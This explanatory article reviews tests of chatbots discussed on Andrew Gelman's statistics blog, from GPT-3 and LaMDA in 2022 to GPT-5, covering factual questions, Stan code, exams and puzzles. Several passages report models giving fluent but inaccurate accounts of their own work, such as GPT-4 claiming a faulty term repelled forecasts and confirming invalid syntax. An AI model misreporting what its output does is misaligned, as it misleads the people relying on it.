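# Andrew Gelman's blog posts testing ChatGPT and other chatbots

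## Who is Andrew Gelman, and how did his blog begin testing chatbots?

Andrew Gelman is a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University. He helps develop Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistical models (models that combine prior information with data), and runs a group blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*. Since January 2022, he and his co-bloggers have published and discussed tests of chatbots there, first on factual questions and later on puzzles and statistical work.

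Gelman ran few of the early tests himself. Bob Carpenter, a co-blogger and computational linguist who also works on Stan, explains on the blog how the models work and reports his own trials, beginning with *OpenAI’s GPT chat bot enters the uncanny valley* (2022). Phil Price, another co-blogger, gave a chatbot a programming task and posted its output in *ChatGPT4 writes Stan code so I don’t have to*. Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, published his tests elsewhere, and Gelman quoted and discussed them. Carpenter is enthusiastic about the technology and Smith is sceptical, which matters because both graded answers by eye. Carpenter called GPT-4 "awesome" in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023), while Smith opened *The AI Illusion*, a March 2022 article in Mind Matters, by calling artificial intelligence an oxymoron.

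### Text predictors and chatbots

GPT-3, made by the company OpenAI, is a large language model: a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It writes by predicting over and over. For every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one) the program computes a score z, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

It then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. When T, the "temperature" setting, is close to zero, the top-scoring token is drawn nearly every time, and the answer to a question hardly changes from one run to the next. At higher values, less likely tokens come up more often. An early draw can shape what follows, since a reply that happens to start with "Yes" will usually go on to support that answer. So the same program can give contradictory answers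 to the same question within a minute.

Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model helpful, because in ordinary documents a question may be followed by an answer, another question or a joke. Carpenter wrote in *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* (2023) that the early models tended to "ramble off topic" and to make things up. A chatbot is a language model with further training, or a special set-up, for answering a user in conversation. OpenAI's further training began with people writing good responses to sample prompts, which the model learned to imitate. The model then generated several responses to the same prompt, people ranked them, and a separate program, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the language model until its responses scored well with the reward model. Carpenter describes the ranking as part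 of the step from the language model GPT-4 to the chatbot ChatGPT. A reader who worked at Google explained on Gelman's blog that the company's LaMDA was a general language model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that also had extra training on dialogue.

Using the set-up alone takes fewer resources. A user writes a few lines at the top of the text to introduce a conversation with a friendly AI assistant, and GPT-3 continues the transcript. Smith used a ready-made version of this that OpenAI offered on its website. When Gelman first wrote about the results, one reader protested that GPT-3 was only a prediction engine, and that judging it as a chatbot was like complaining that a car engine makes a terrible car. Others answered that OpenAI itself offered GPT-3 for chatting.

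### The dispute of January 2022

In late 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the head of Google's AI group in Seattle, published an article based on his conversations with LaMDA. He concluded that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Much of the argument depends on the phrase "in any falsifiable sense". If a program replies just as a person who understands would, no observation can show that it lacks understanding, so a sceptic has to get it to give replies that such a person would not.

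The conversations were impressive. In one, Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room, and Bob moves them under a sofa cushion. Asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA said the drawer, which requires distinguishing where Alice believes the glasses are from where they actually are. When asked whether it was a philosophical zombie (a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience), LaMDA replied that it had consciousness and feelings. Smith reproduced the exchange in Mind Matters' *Turing Tests Are Terribly Misleading*, including LaMDA's follow-up, "You'll just have to take my word for it." Agüera y Arcas warned that his examples were anecdotal and that LaMDA's responses were sometimes nonsensical, but he also called the exchanges typical enough.

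Smith could not check any of this, because Google kept LaMDA closed to outsiders. He put questions of his own to GPT-3 instead and published the results on 3 January 2022. He asked several of them repeatedly:

- *Is it safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes?* Four answers. Two were yes, one of them on the ground that spiral stairs curve outwards. One was no. The remaining one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?"
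- *Who is the President of the United States?* Six answers, none of which named Joe Biden. The nearest thing to a reply was "Lincoln"; another was "Are you sure you want to know?"
- *Why is there a correlation between how often Trump tweets the word "great" and the high temperature in Pyongyang three days later?* Eight answers, and not one raised the possibility of coincidence. GPT-3 wrote about North Korea's foreign trade, the prices of corn and krill, and inflation in Argentina.

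One of the eighteen answers was acceptable. Smith concluded that statistical patterns can create an illusion of conversation without any understanding of the words. He worried more about algorithms that decide on loans, job applications and prison sentences, because they cannot distinguish a useful pattern from a meaningless one.

Gelman found the answers hilarious. His first thought was that chatbots are supposed to chat, and that people who want answers should use a search engine. He added that AI programs were already amazing and would only get better. He was bothered that Smith and Agüera y Arcas had used different programs and different questions in their articles, and that each had picked examples that suited his thesis. A reader made one comparison possible by telling GPT-3 the story of Alice's glasses. In GPT-3's answer, Alice went to the sofa cushion, where Bob had hidden them. That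 hints at a real difference between the programs, though it compares a single conversation with a published showpiece.

### Twelve questions, three runs each

Gelman could think of several explanations. Agüera y Arcas might have chosen questions that LaMDA handled well, or tuned the program until it gave the replies he wanted. Smith might have hunted for trick questions. Or LaMDA might be much better than GPT-3. In his February 2022 post *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help*, Gelman asked for the data he needed to decide among these explanations.

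His design would give both LaMDA and GPT-3 all twelve questions, eight from Agüera y Arcas and four from Smith. Because the answers vary at random, each program would get each question three times, each time in a fresh conversation, for a total of 36 answers per program. Both programs had to run on the same settings as before, with no special training, and every answer would count, with no selection or editing. If LaMDA did badly on Smith's questions, the choice of questions would explain much of the contrast. If it did badly on questions that it had answered brilliantly in the article, selection or tuning would be the more likely explanation. If it did well on all twelve while GPT-3 did badly, LaMDA was the better program.

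Eight of the questions came from Agüera y Arcas. Five were whether the chatbot is a philosophical zombie, what its favourite island is, whether it has a sense of smell, whether a carnation is red, and how you know if a thing loves you back. The other three were whether it follows the opening of the story about Alice, what it makes of "I dropped the bowling ball on the bottle and it broke", and what it makes of the same sentence with a violin dropped on the bowling ball. Smith's questions were about the staircase, the president, Pyongyang, and whether Treasury rates or the temperature in Curtin, Australia, would better predict changes in stock prices.

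The list has problems as a test. The items about the zombie, the island and the thing that loves one back have no answers that anyone could check. The item about Alice stops at "Are you with me so far?", before Bob comes in, so it omits the interesting part of the original conversation, and a plain "yes" would pass. Gelman also didn't say how to score the answers. But the list was good enough for his purpose, which was to see raw output.

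Two of the questions, Pyongyang and Curtin, concern spurious correlation, a statistical association between two quantities that have no meaningful connection. The Pyongyang question is slightly misleading because its wording, "why is there a correlation", implies that there is a reason. A good answer would reject that premise and explain that nobody knows of a mechanism and that such correlations are easy to find by searching. An analyst who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs of series at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 to show a statistically significant correlation. The oddly specific lag of three days suggests that somebody may have tried several lags.

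A chatbot that answered the question about Curtin well would choose the Treasury rates, which affect what companies pay to borrow and what investors will pay for future profits. It would add that any past correlation between share prices and the weather in one Australian town will probably not hold in new data. Smith explained in a comment on Gelman's post that this correlation does exist, and that an automated investing program might find it and bet on it. He added that checking a pattern against held-back data doesn't solve the problem if the analyst keeps trying new predictors until one passes.

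One reader, who had worked at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, disputed the premise, writing that the firm made money on predictors that nobody there could explain. He argued that an implausible predictor needs more evidence, but he would trade on Curtin's temperature if the correlation were 20 standard errors from zero. The disagreement is fairly small, because an estimate of how much more evidence the temperature would need than the Treasury rates would satisfy him and probably most statisticians. GPT-3 was far from giving such an estimate. Smith proposed what he called the Smith test, in which a computer labels correlations as meaningful or meaningless, and Mind Matters printed two of his trials. GPT-3 labeled a link between Trump's tweeting of the word "government" and the price of orange juice as probably meaningful. It gave the same label to a link between interest rates and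 the length of Nobel Prize winners' names.

### What came back

Smith gave Agüera y Arcas's questions to GPT-3 without changing any settings, and Gelman described the responses as "amusingly unimpressive". Agüera y Arcas did not reply, although Gelman had tried to reach him once through a colleague at Google and once by direct email. Smith supposed that Google did not allow its staff to respond.

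So half of the design was never filled in. In the half that Smith completed, GPT-3 did badly on questions that LaMDA had apparently handled well, so trick questions cannot be the whole reason for GPT-3's poor results in January. It remained unknown whether LaMDA's published answers were typical. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), Gelman wrote that he suspected some special training together with "some serious editing", though he did not accuse Agüera y Arcas of lying. He added that he did not know what to do with Google's claims without a demonstration that others could repeat.

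Gelman ended the February post by suggesting that chatbots would be more useful if they openly admitted to being computers and didn't try to emulate people. Companies often want a chatbot to pass for a person, for instance when it handles customer complaints. Gelman thought this worked against the user, because the "convincing flow of bullshit" that hides the machine also gets in the way of helping anyone. By bullshit he means plausible text produced without attention to whether it answers the question.

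On 18 March Smith repeated some of his January questions to GPT-3 and this time got sensible answers. GPT-3 now advised against walking downstairs backwards both times he asked, and replied every time that there was no known reason for the Pyongyang correlation. Other answers changed overnight. On 18 March GPT-3 did not choose between a match and a bat for starting a campfire, and on 19 March it chose the match. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label training data, and he wrongly inferred that they were rewriting bad answers by hand. Gelman repeated the suspicion on the blog. Katyanna Quach, a reporter for *The Register*, obtained a denial from OpenAI, Smith said that he had been mistaken, and Gelman added a correction and changed his headline.

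Several readers attributed the difference in Smith's results to randomness, but that does not fit very well with his report that he kept getting the same evasive answer on one day and the same good answer on the next. Another reader offered a better explanation by pointing out that Smith's answers of 18 March matched a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-001, and those of 19 March matched its successor, text-davinci-002. If that is right, Gelman's condition of unchanged settings was not strict enough, because the model can change even when the settings don't, and a replication has to record the version too.

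Gelman tried GPT-3 himself in the same discussion. When he asked for the cube of 123, it gave 1728, which is the cube of 12 (the right answer is 1,860,867). For the cube of 111 it gave 1331, the cube of 11, so both answers were the cube of the number without its last digit. But it cubed 110 and 112 correctly. He did not present this as a criticism, and said the failures were as interesting to understand as the successes.

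### Carpenter's rerun

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In early 2023, about a year after Gelman's request, Carpenter asked it the twelve questions and published the answers in *ChatGPT can write talks about brms and run a D&D game*. He rated 12 out of 12 as "answered sensibly". He attributed the difference from the year before to training with human feedback, which turns a language model into a cooperative chatbot.

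Gelman had asked for 36 answers. Carpenter printed 13, two to the question about zombies and one to each of the others. Most of them are hard to fault. ChatGPT took the bottle to be what broke in one sentence and the violin in the other, and it explained why it advised against the staircase. It named Joe Biden as president as of September 2021, when it said its knowledge stopped, and added that this might have changed. In five of the twelve cases, the reply began by saying that it came from an AI language model. On the zombie question, ChatGPT denied having any consciousness, whereas LaMDA had claimed to have feelings. In this respect at least, OpenAI's chatbot behaved roughly as Gelman had recommended.

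Of the two statistical answers, the one on Pyongyang is better. ChatGPT rejected the premise and wrote that correlation is not causation, that correlations between unrelated variables are easy to find by chance, and that any such correlation would be coincidental. That covers most of what a good answer needs. The answer on Curtin is vaguer. It explains that Treasury rates can have a significant effect on the stock market through the cost of borrowing, but it also suggests that both quantities may be indicators of broader economic trends, and that Curtin's temperature "could be seen as a proxy" for economic or environmental conditions. It never states which of the two would predict better, which was the question. "Sensible" is a fair description by the standard of GPT-3 in January 2022, though a statistics instructor might well have taken off marks.

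### How much twelve sensible answers can show

Gelman's three runs per question would have guarded against relying on a single lucky answer. GPT-3 answered the staircase question correctly once in four attempts, so anyone who asked only once had a fair chance of recording a success. But three runs are still few. In 2020, GPT-3 was right roughly half the time, succeeding on 71 of 157 commonsense tests, according to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022). A model that is right exactly half the time has a ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, chance of answering a question correctly in all three runs. Over twelve questions, it would do so for one or two by luck alone.

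Carpenter's result is stronger than that. A model that is right half the time would get twelve out of twelve only once in 4,096 attempts on average. Suppose the model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A perfect score then has probability p¹², which falls to 5% at p = 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78. So the 95% lower bound on the model's success rate is about 78%, and a chatbot that fails on one question in five could still have produced Carpenter's result without unusual luck. If a stricter grader failed the Curtin answer, the model would score 11 out of 12 and the bound would drop to about 66%.

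Even these figures assume that the twelve questions are a random sample of the questions one cares about, which they are not. Agüera y Arcas picked eight that showed LaMDA at its best and Smith picked four that showed GPT-3 at its worst, and it is hard to say what larger set of questions they could represent. The questions had also been public for a year, so there may have been contamination, which means that test questions or answers are in the material a model trains on or can look up. ChatGPT reported that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before Smith's article and Gelman's list appeared, so ordinary web text is a less likely source, but OpenAI continued training with human feedback after that date.

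Comparing models on the same questions doesn't require a random sample, and this comparison gives better evidence of improvement. On the questions about the staircase, the president and Pyongyang, GPT-3 gave one acceptable answer in eighteen in January 2022, and ChatGPT gave three in three a year later. Smith chose these questions because GPT-3 failed them, which makes any later model look better, but bad luck does not explain the failures. A model that was right half the time on the Pyongyang question would have only a 1 in 256 chance of missing it eight times in a row. ChatGPT's good answer to that question could have been luck, since Carpenter printed only one.

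## How have chatbots done on statistics problems and code?

Carpenter and Price ran most of the statistical tests on the blog. Gelman asked GPT-3 to compute a few cubes in 2022, and in 2025 he supplied a model that Carpenter gave to GPT-5, but he mostly commented on other people's results. The tests are informal, usually one conversation about something the tester needed anyway. Their advantage over the twelve questions of 2022 is that many of the posts print the code, so readers can check it.

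Carpenter's first statistical prompt, in December 2022, was a request for an introduction "for" Gelman at a seminar on poststratification, which corrects a survey by reweighting groups to match their shares of the population. The reply, printed in *OpenAI’s GPT chat bot enters the uncanny valley*, was a speech for Gelman to give rather than one introducing him, a mistake Carpenter blamed on the word "for" in the prompt. The speech correctly described the purpose of poststratification and included a promise to explain the calculations later.

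### A correct formula with a wrong explanation

In early 2023 Carpenter asked ChatGPT for slides introducing Bayesian workflow and brms, an R package that turns a short regression formula into a Stan program. The general slides were fine for an introductory talk. When he asked for code, ChatGPT wrote a multilevel model (a regression whose intercepts or slopes may differ between groups) that used a US state's population density, median income and share of college graduates to predict whether it votes Democratic.

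The code looks professional but contains mistakes that a brms user would find. The plotting command looks for state effects under names that start with "b", but brms starts those names with "r", so the command finds nothing. The slide about the posterior package loads it but never uses it. ChatGPT wrote that the priors "reflect our prior beliefs", but the prior for each slope is a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, and the example has income in dollars. A slope of 2 per dollar would mean that a $1,000 difference in median income shifts the log-odds of a Democratic vote by 2,000, which is implausibly large.

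Carpenter went on to ask for a version in which the intercept and the slopes both vary by state. ChatGPT wrote the term `(pop_density + med_income + pct_college | state)`, and he asked whether the varying intercept was implicit in that notation. It is, because brms adds an intercept to such a term unless the user writes a zero in it. With a single predictor x, the model for observation i in state s is

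logit Pr(yᵢ = 1) = (α + aₛ) + (β + bₛ)xᵢ

Here α and β are the average intercept and slope, and aₛ and bₛ are the state's departures from them, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The varying intercept is aₛ.

ChatGPT answered "Yes, that's correct!" It then explained that the intercept was "a fixed effect that is the same across all states", but its next sentence began with "Therefore" and concluded that the intercept varies by state. These two claims contradict each other. If α is 0.2 and aₛ is 0.6 in Vermont and −0.6 in Wyoming, the intercepts are 0.8 and −0.4. They would both be 0.2 only if every aₛ were zero. Carpenter printed the answer without comment. The formula was right and would have fitted the intended model, but the explanation would have confused someone learning brms from it about what that model was.

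### GPT-4 and a forecasting model

Price gave GPT-4 a harder job, asking it for a program that did the same things as a Stan model he had spent almost a full day writing to forecast monthly data. The program needed an effect for each month of the year that drifted over time, so that if March dropped after several high years, it would probably stay low. It also needed a local trend and "soft" limits to push forecasts away from implausibly low or high values.

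GPT-4 replied with a complete program and a note on where it had met each requirement, but it got the drifting effects wrong. The program used a single set of twelve month effects for the whole series, so the March effect could not change from one year to the next. It also tied March's effect to February's instead of to the previous March's. Price's post doesn't mention this mistake, but it fits his complaint that GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that ran but fitted a different model from the one he had specified.

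He did notice that the limits failed. He had set them at half the lowest and twice the highest value in the data, and the forecasts went far outside them. The formulas explain part of this. For each limit c, the first program added to the log probability the term

log Pr(Y > c), where Y ~ normal(ŷ, σ)

and ŷ is the fitted value. This works for the lower limit, since the term grows as ŷ rises away from it. For the upper limit it does the opposite of what Price wanted. With c = 10 and σ = 1, the term is about −15 when ŷ is 5, −0.7 when ŷ is 10, and almost zero when ŷ is 15, so the program rewarded fitted values for crossing the limit. GPT-4 described the term as "repelling the forecasts from the upper limit". A later repair used log Pr(Y < c) for both limits, which fixed the upper one and broke the lower one. Price eventually replaced the whole approach with a sort of exponential repulsion.

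Other errors were easier to see. When the program crashed because an array was too short to hold the future months, GPT-4 lengthened the array but did not change the loop that filled it. Price asked whether `target -=` was acceptable Stan syntax, and GPT-4 incorrectly answered that it was. He compared using GPT-4 to working with a good intern who is forgetful and a bit scattered.

Even so, the job took about 2.5 hours, compared with about six for the original. Readers objected that Price already knew how to build the model, and he conceded that without that experience he might have needed another half hour, or possibly two hours. Two extra hours would still leave a saving of an hour and a half, though this is one programmer's guess about one program. His experience probably also helped because he knew what the forecasts should look like.

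### Arithmetic, plots and a database query

In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (August 2023), Carpenter tried to teach GPT-4 long multiplication the way one might teach a person. His prompt listed the products of all pairs of digits and worked through examples up to 234 × 567. The method splits each number into hundreds, tens and ones, multiplies every part of one number by every part of the other, and adds the products one at a time. GPT-4 then correctly multiplied 423 by 567 to get 239,841, and 2,357 by 15 to get 35,355. With two four-digit numbers, it still found the intermediate products but added them up incorrectly.

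The method adds nine products for two three-digit numbers and sixteen for two four-digit numbers. It copies out the remaining terms at every step, so adding n products means writing n(n + 1)/2 terms, which is 45 for nine products and 136 for sixteen. If a model wrote each term correctly 99% of the time, it would complete the shorter sum without error 64% of the time and the longer one only 25% of the time. So a small error rate could produce this sort of failure even if the model followed the method. Carpenter's title originally continued "but not 4-digit multiplication", but he cut those words because he had only shown that his own prompt didn't work. The evidence for success with three-digit numbers is also weak, since he printed just one new product.

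Carpenter heard about better remedies at a workshop in Berkeley that month. Nayoung Lee, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had trained models to write the digits of an answer in reverse. This helps because carries move from right to left, so a model that writes the leading digit first has to work out all the carries before it starts. The simpler remedy was to let GPT call a calculator, and then "the problem goes away".

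Carpenter (2023), in *Slides on large language models for statisticians*, wrote that GPT-4 generated all of his plotting code and much of his other Python. In *GPT today*, from May 2024, he described asking GPT-4 to simulate and plot Buffon's needle, an old probability experiment in which needles are dropped on a floor with parallel cracks. If the needles are as long as the distance between cracks, a fraction 2/π (about 0.637) of them should cross a crack, so dividing 2 by the observed fraction gives an estimate of π.

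Carpenter specified 2,000 needles of length 1 on a floor 16 units wide with 17 cracks, which puts the cracks exactly 1 unit apart if there is one at each edge. GPT-4's code put in 18 cracks. That narrows the gaps to 16/17 of a unit and raises the expected share of crossings to about 0.667, so anyone who used the simulation to estimate π would get about 3.00. Carpenter rightly called the code "very neat and well organized" and criticised only the pictures, noting that the second one no longer distinguished the needles that crossed a crack from those that didn't. The extra crack hardly mattered to him, since he wanted a picture and had one in two minutes.

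In October 2024 he tried o1-preview, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). His post *ChatGPT o1-preview can code Stan* (2024) reports that the model simulated Galileo's experiment with balls on an inclined plane and wrote a Stan model that looked good to him. As far as he could tell the algebra was all right, "much better than earlier versions", though he thought he still wrote better Stan models. In *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galileo's inclined plane experiment*, Carpenter reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a whole tutorial on the same experiment in under five minutes, including the mathematics, code and plots, and that he would have given a student an A for it.

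Price was less happy in 2025. *Which AI coding assistant should I be using?* describes his attempt to get OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write a database query across four tables. The query had to find the customers in a certain group, look up their electricity meters, find the times at which the group had been selected for some action, and retrieve the meters' readings at those times. The tables used different names for the same thing, such as "customer_id" and "customer_number". Price expected the model to get the query right, but each attempt failed with a new problem, often a mismatched name, and he spent more time working with the model than it would have taken to write the query himself. An option for longer thinking took more time and still produced buggy code.

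A friend recommended Claude Code, which can read all the files in a project. That could help with mismatched names, but Price was afraid it would read files he didn't want it to. He still wrote that ChatGPT almost always gave him better code than he wrote on his own, in much less time. The query was an exception, though the task was more long and fiddly than difficult.

### GPT-5 and Gelman's measurement-error model

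The most impressive statistical result on the blog dates from September 2025. Gelman often complains that Stan is slow, and Carpenter, who was working on faster methods, asked him for an example. Gelman sent a model for a regression in which the predictor is measured with error:

- xᵢ ~ normal(μₓ, σₓ), the true value of the predictor
- yᵢ ~ normal(a + bxᵢ, σ), the outcome
- x\*ᵢ ~ normal(xᵢ, σₓ\*), the measured value, with σₓ\* known

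The analyst sees y and x\* but never x, so Stan has to estimate every xᵢ along with the five other parameters, for a total of 105 unknowns with 100 observations. In *Show, don’t tell*, Carpenter added priors, but the model still ran badly. Even after he increased the number of draws tenfold, the draws were so similar to one another that 100 of them gave about as much information as one independent draw.

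He suspected that the x's could go, but wrote that he was terrible at this kind of mathematics, so he asked GPT-5. To integrate out the unknown true values is to average over everything each xᵢ might be, weighting each possibility by its probability, so that only a, b, μₓ, σ and σₓ remain. For one observation, the quantity to find is

p(yᵢ, x\*ᵢ) = ∫ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) p(x\*ᵢ | xᵢ) p(xᵢ) dxᵢ

GPT-5 split this into p(x\*ᵢ) and p(yᵢ | x\*ᵢ). The measured value is the true value plus an independent error, so their variances add, and x\*ᵢ is normal with mean μₓ and variance σₓ² + σₓ\*². After seeing x\*ᵢ, one's knowledge of xᵢ is normal with variance and mean

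ṽ = 1 / (1/σₓ² + 1/σₓ\*²)

μ̃ᵢ = ṽ (μₓ/σₓ² + x\*ᵢ/σₓ\*²)

The mean is a compromise between the population average and the measurement, with more weight on whichever has the smaller variance. Since yᵢ depends on xᵢ through a straight line, it follows that

yᵢ | x\*ᵢ ~ normal(a + bμ̃ᵢ, √(σ² + b²ṽ))

If the true slope b is 2 and all three variances are 1, then ṽ is 1/2 and μ̃ᵢ is halfway between μₓ and x\*ᵢ. The expected outcome is a + 2(μₓ + x\*ᵢ)/2 = a + μₓ + x\*ᵢ, so the slope on the measured predictor is 1, half the true slope. The residual variance is 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3. The usual regression formulas give the same answer. The covariance of y and x\* is 2 and the variance of x\* is 2, so the slope is 1. The variance of y is 5, of which the regression accounts for 2, leaving 3.

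GPT-5's program worked on the first try. Its results matched those from a much longer run of the full model, which is a good check because that run doesn't use GPT-5's algebra. Every two draws now carried about as much information as one independent draw, roughly a fiftyfold gain per draw. Carpenter also had GPT-5 write out the derivation for the *Stan User's Guide*, and planned to double-check all the mathematics until he understood it thoroughly. He recalled that GPT-3.5 could barely write a valid Stan program for linear regression.

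A comment under the post is evidently by Gelman, since the commenter mentions sending Carpenter the program. He called the integration a good idea in practice but preferred to keep the x's in the model because that makes it easier to extend. He wanted a faster algorithm that could fit the model as he had written it. He added that the joint normal solution is standard in econometrics and that the model came from a post he had written some years earlier. GPT-5 may therefore have trained on both the problem and the textbook solution, though it still had to work the solution into Carpenter's program.

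### Exam scores and contamination

Contamination is a bigger worry with exams, where the questions and answers often circulate together. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it advertised the model's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* objected that OpenAI may have tested the model on its own training data. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* quotes the programmer Horace He, who tried GPT-4 on the easiest problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall among the old problems is 1 in 184,756. A difference in difficulty could also explain the gap, but only if the recent problems were much harder.

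OpenAI had looked for contamination by taking three strings of 50 characters from each question and searching the training data for them. A correspondent named Franco raised doubts about this method with Gelman. It can miss a reworded copy of a question, because the copy may contain none of the three strings. An investment blog excerpted Gelman's reply of 16 August 2023 in *AI, Training Data, and Output (plus a dominatrix)* (2023). Gelman wrote that the chatbot could evidently produce text that corresponded closely to correct answers, and that students often learn to match patterns too. But for most students, he wrote, learning the subject is a more effective strategy than matching patterns without understanding. That is a reason to trust a student's score, but it doesn't automatically apply to a program trained on far more old exams than any student could read.

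Smith ran into the same problem on a small scale. In October 2022 he gave GPT-3 two questions from his introductory statistics midterm, and it failed both. ChatGPT later answered both correctly. In Mind Matters' *Text Generators, Education, and Critical Thinking*, he offered two explanations. ChatGPT might have trained on the questions, since he posts all his tests and answers online, or the people who fine-tuned it might have responded to his conversations with it. He didn't mention that the model might have improved in general. Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) allows for this, arguing that developers who learn of a failure try to build something more general than a patch for that one question. The two correct answers don't show which explanation is right.

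New questions are a better test, and Smith had some from a final exam he gave after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT got some of them right. Smith printed four that it got wrong but didn't report how many he had asked. One of the four concerned a method for predicting divorce, tried on 204 couples. The method was right about 123 of the 167 couples who stayed married and 17 of the 37 who divorced. Smith asked how likely a couple was to divorce if the method predicted that they would. It predicted divorce for 44 + 17 = 61 couples, and 17 of them, or 28%, divorced. ChatGPT answered 46%, which is 17/37, the probability that the method had predicted divorce for a couple who divorced. People often confuse these two probabilities too.

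ChatGPT also failed to object to an argument that every rejected job application makes the next one more likely to succeed. Every student in the class caught the fallacy, though Smith had discussed it with them in several other settings. The grade for a third answer is more debatable. Smith asked why one should be sceptical of a psychologist who built a model after he knew which couples had split up, then reported 82.5% accuracy in predicting divorces. Smith wanted the term for forming a hypothesis after seeing the results. ChatGPT didn't give it, but it listed overfitting as a common problem, which is close to Smith's own complaint that the psychologist had searched his data for whatever correlated with divorce.

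McGee and Sadler made a more systematic comparison in *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (2025). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini the same 16 questions from an exam that first-year statistics graduate students had taken in October 2022. GPT-3.5 would have failed, GPT-4 did well, and GPT-4o-mini fell in between. All three models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

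## What did the puzzle failures show about fluency and understanding?

In 2025 and 2026 Gelman discussed several puzzles, most of them run by Gary Smith, to which chatbots gave long, cheerful and wrong answers. Lack of knowledge may explain a poor result in a statistics exam, but it hardly explains these failures, because two of the puzzles require only the rules of a familiar game.

### Two games that stayed the same

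Smith tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek. He told each chatbot that he wanted to discuss "90-degree tic-tac-toe", which turns the usual 3×3 grid 90 degrees to the right. He then asked whether turning it right or left would be better, and which would be harder for expert players. Gelman posted the answers in February 2025 as *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*.

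The turn changes nothing. Number the squares so that the rows are 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9. A turn to the right moves the corners around in the order 1, 3, 9, 7 and the edges in the order 2, 6, 8, 4, while the centre stays put. The eight winning lines then move as follows:

| Line before the turn | Squares it covers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 3-6-9 |
| 4-5-6 | 2-5-8 |
| 7-8-9 | 1-4-7 |
| 1-4-7 | 1-2-3 |
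| 2-5-8 | 4-5-6 |
| 3-6-9 | 7-8-9 |
| 1-5-9 | 3-5-7 |
| 3-5-7 | 1-5-9 |

The grid has the same eight lines of three before and after the turn, so the ways to win don't change. A turn to the left just reverses the moves. An empty grid also looks the same after the turn, so the players have nothing new to get used to.

Of the four, o1 came closest, writing that the gameplay "might remain the same", but it then recommended a right turn for an approachable game and a left turn for experts. Gemini wrote that the rotation would "significantly alter the strategy". DeepSeek and Copilot, like o1, wrote that experts would find the left turn harder. Gelman's favourite answer was DeepSeek's explanation that the left turn breaks experts' "muscle memory". Smith tried the game again in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and Gelman saw no improvement.

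Smith had taken the idea from a chess puzzle by Abhijit Mahabal, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter forwarded to him. Gelman reprinted it in *Retroactively Validated Hype*. Mahabal described to o1 a variant in which knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves. The piece next to the rook is now called a bishop but moves like a knight, so the game is ordinary chess with two names exchanged, but o1 wrote that the variant "adds a fresh layer of complexity".

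Hofstadter suggested a third change, to make the knight look like a bishop and the bishop like a knight. The piece beside the rook then looks like a knight as well, so a spectator who couldn't hear the players name the pieces would see a normal game. After 28 seconds of what the program labelled as thinking, o1 wrote 1,406 words and ended by recommending the "unfamiliar dynamics" of pieces that "look (and move) entirely unlike their standard counterparts".

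### A harder puzzle

Connections, a daily word game in *The New York Times*, gives weaker evidence. Players sort 16 words into four groups of four, and only one of about 2.6 million possible sortings is correct. Smith gave o1 the puzzle of 6 January 2025 and reported the results in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Flunk Word Game Connections* (2025). One group consisted of words for breathing hard (PUFF, GASP, HEAVE and PANT). A harder group consisted of words for a person's rear end with the last letter removed (BOOT, RUM, ARS and BUT).

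o1 got it wrong twice, in two different ways. It listed PICNIC as a type of "movement or air" in one answer and ABC as food or drink in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude and Copilot also failed, and Copilot used three of the words twice and left out three others.

Smith mentioned "a few valid connections", which somewhat understates how well o1 did. In each attempt, two of its groups had three words that belonged together, such as GASP, HEAVE and PANT. Four words drawn at random have only about an 11% chance of including such a trio. One puzzle is also a very small sample. Samdarshi, Mustafa and colleagues tested language models on 438 games in *Connecting the Dots*, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved 18%. Novice human players did better. But a model with that success rate would still fail on 82% of puzzles, so Smith's result can't distinguish it from one that never solves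 any.

### Writing on autopilot

Gelman thinks chatbots write like a well-read person on autopilot. He could imagine answering the chess question by saying that it was interesting and that there must be some subtleties, if he weren't paying full attention or if the question were about a game he knows less well, such as cricket. He sometimes reads research articles this way too, "listening to the music without paying attention to the words".

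Gelman also compares the chatbot to a student in an essay exam who reads the question and decides whether to answer it or resort to bullshit. A student who bullshits writes a stream of associations of the right length, arranged to look like earlier writing on the topic. Gelman writes that such a student is still intelligent, but that the bullshitting isn't the product of an intelligent process, or at least shows intelligence without reflection. He therefore suggests thinking of intelligence as "something you do rather than something you are".

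If intelligence is a property that a program has or lacks, o1's chess advice is evidence that o1 lacks it, but if intelligence is an activity, the advice shows only that o1 didn't engage in it on that occasion. The next question would then be what prompts o1 to do so. Gelman guessed that o1 might do better if someone told it to focus because the pieces had only changed labels, but he didn't try this.

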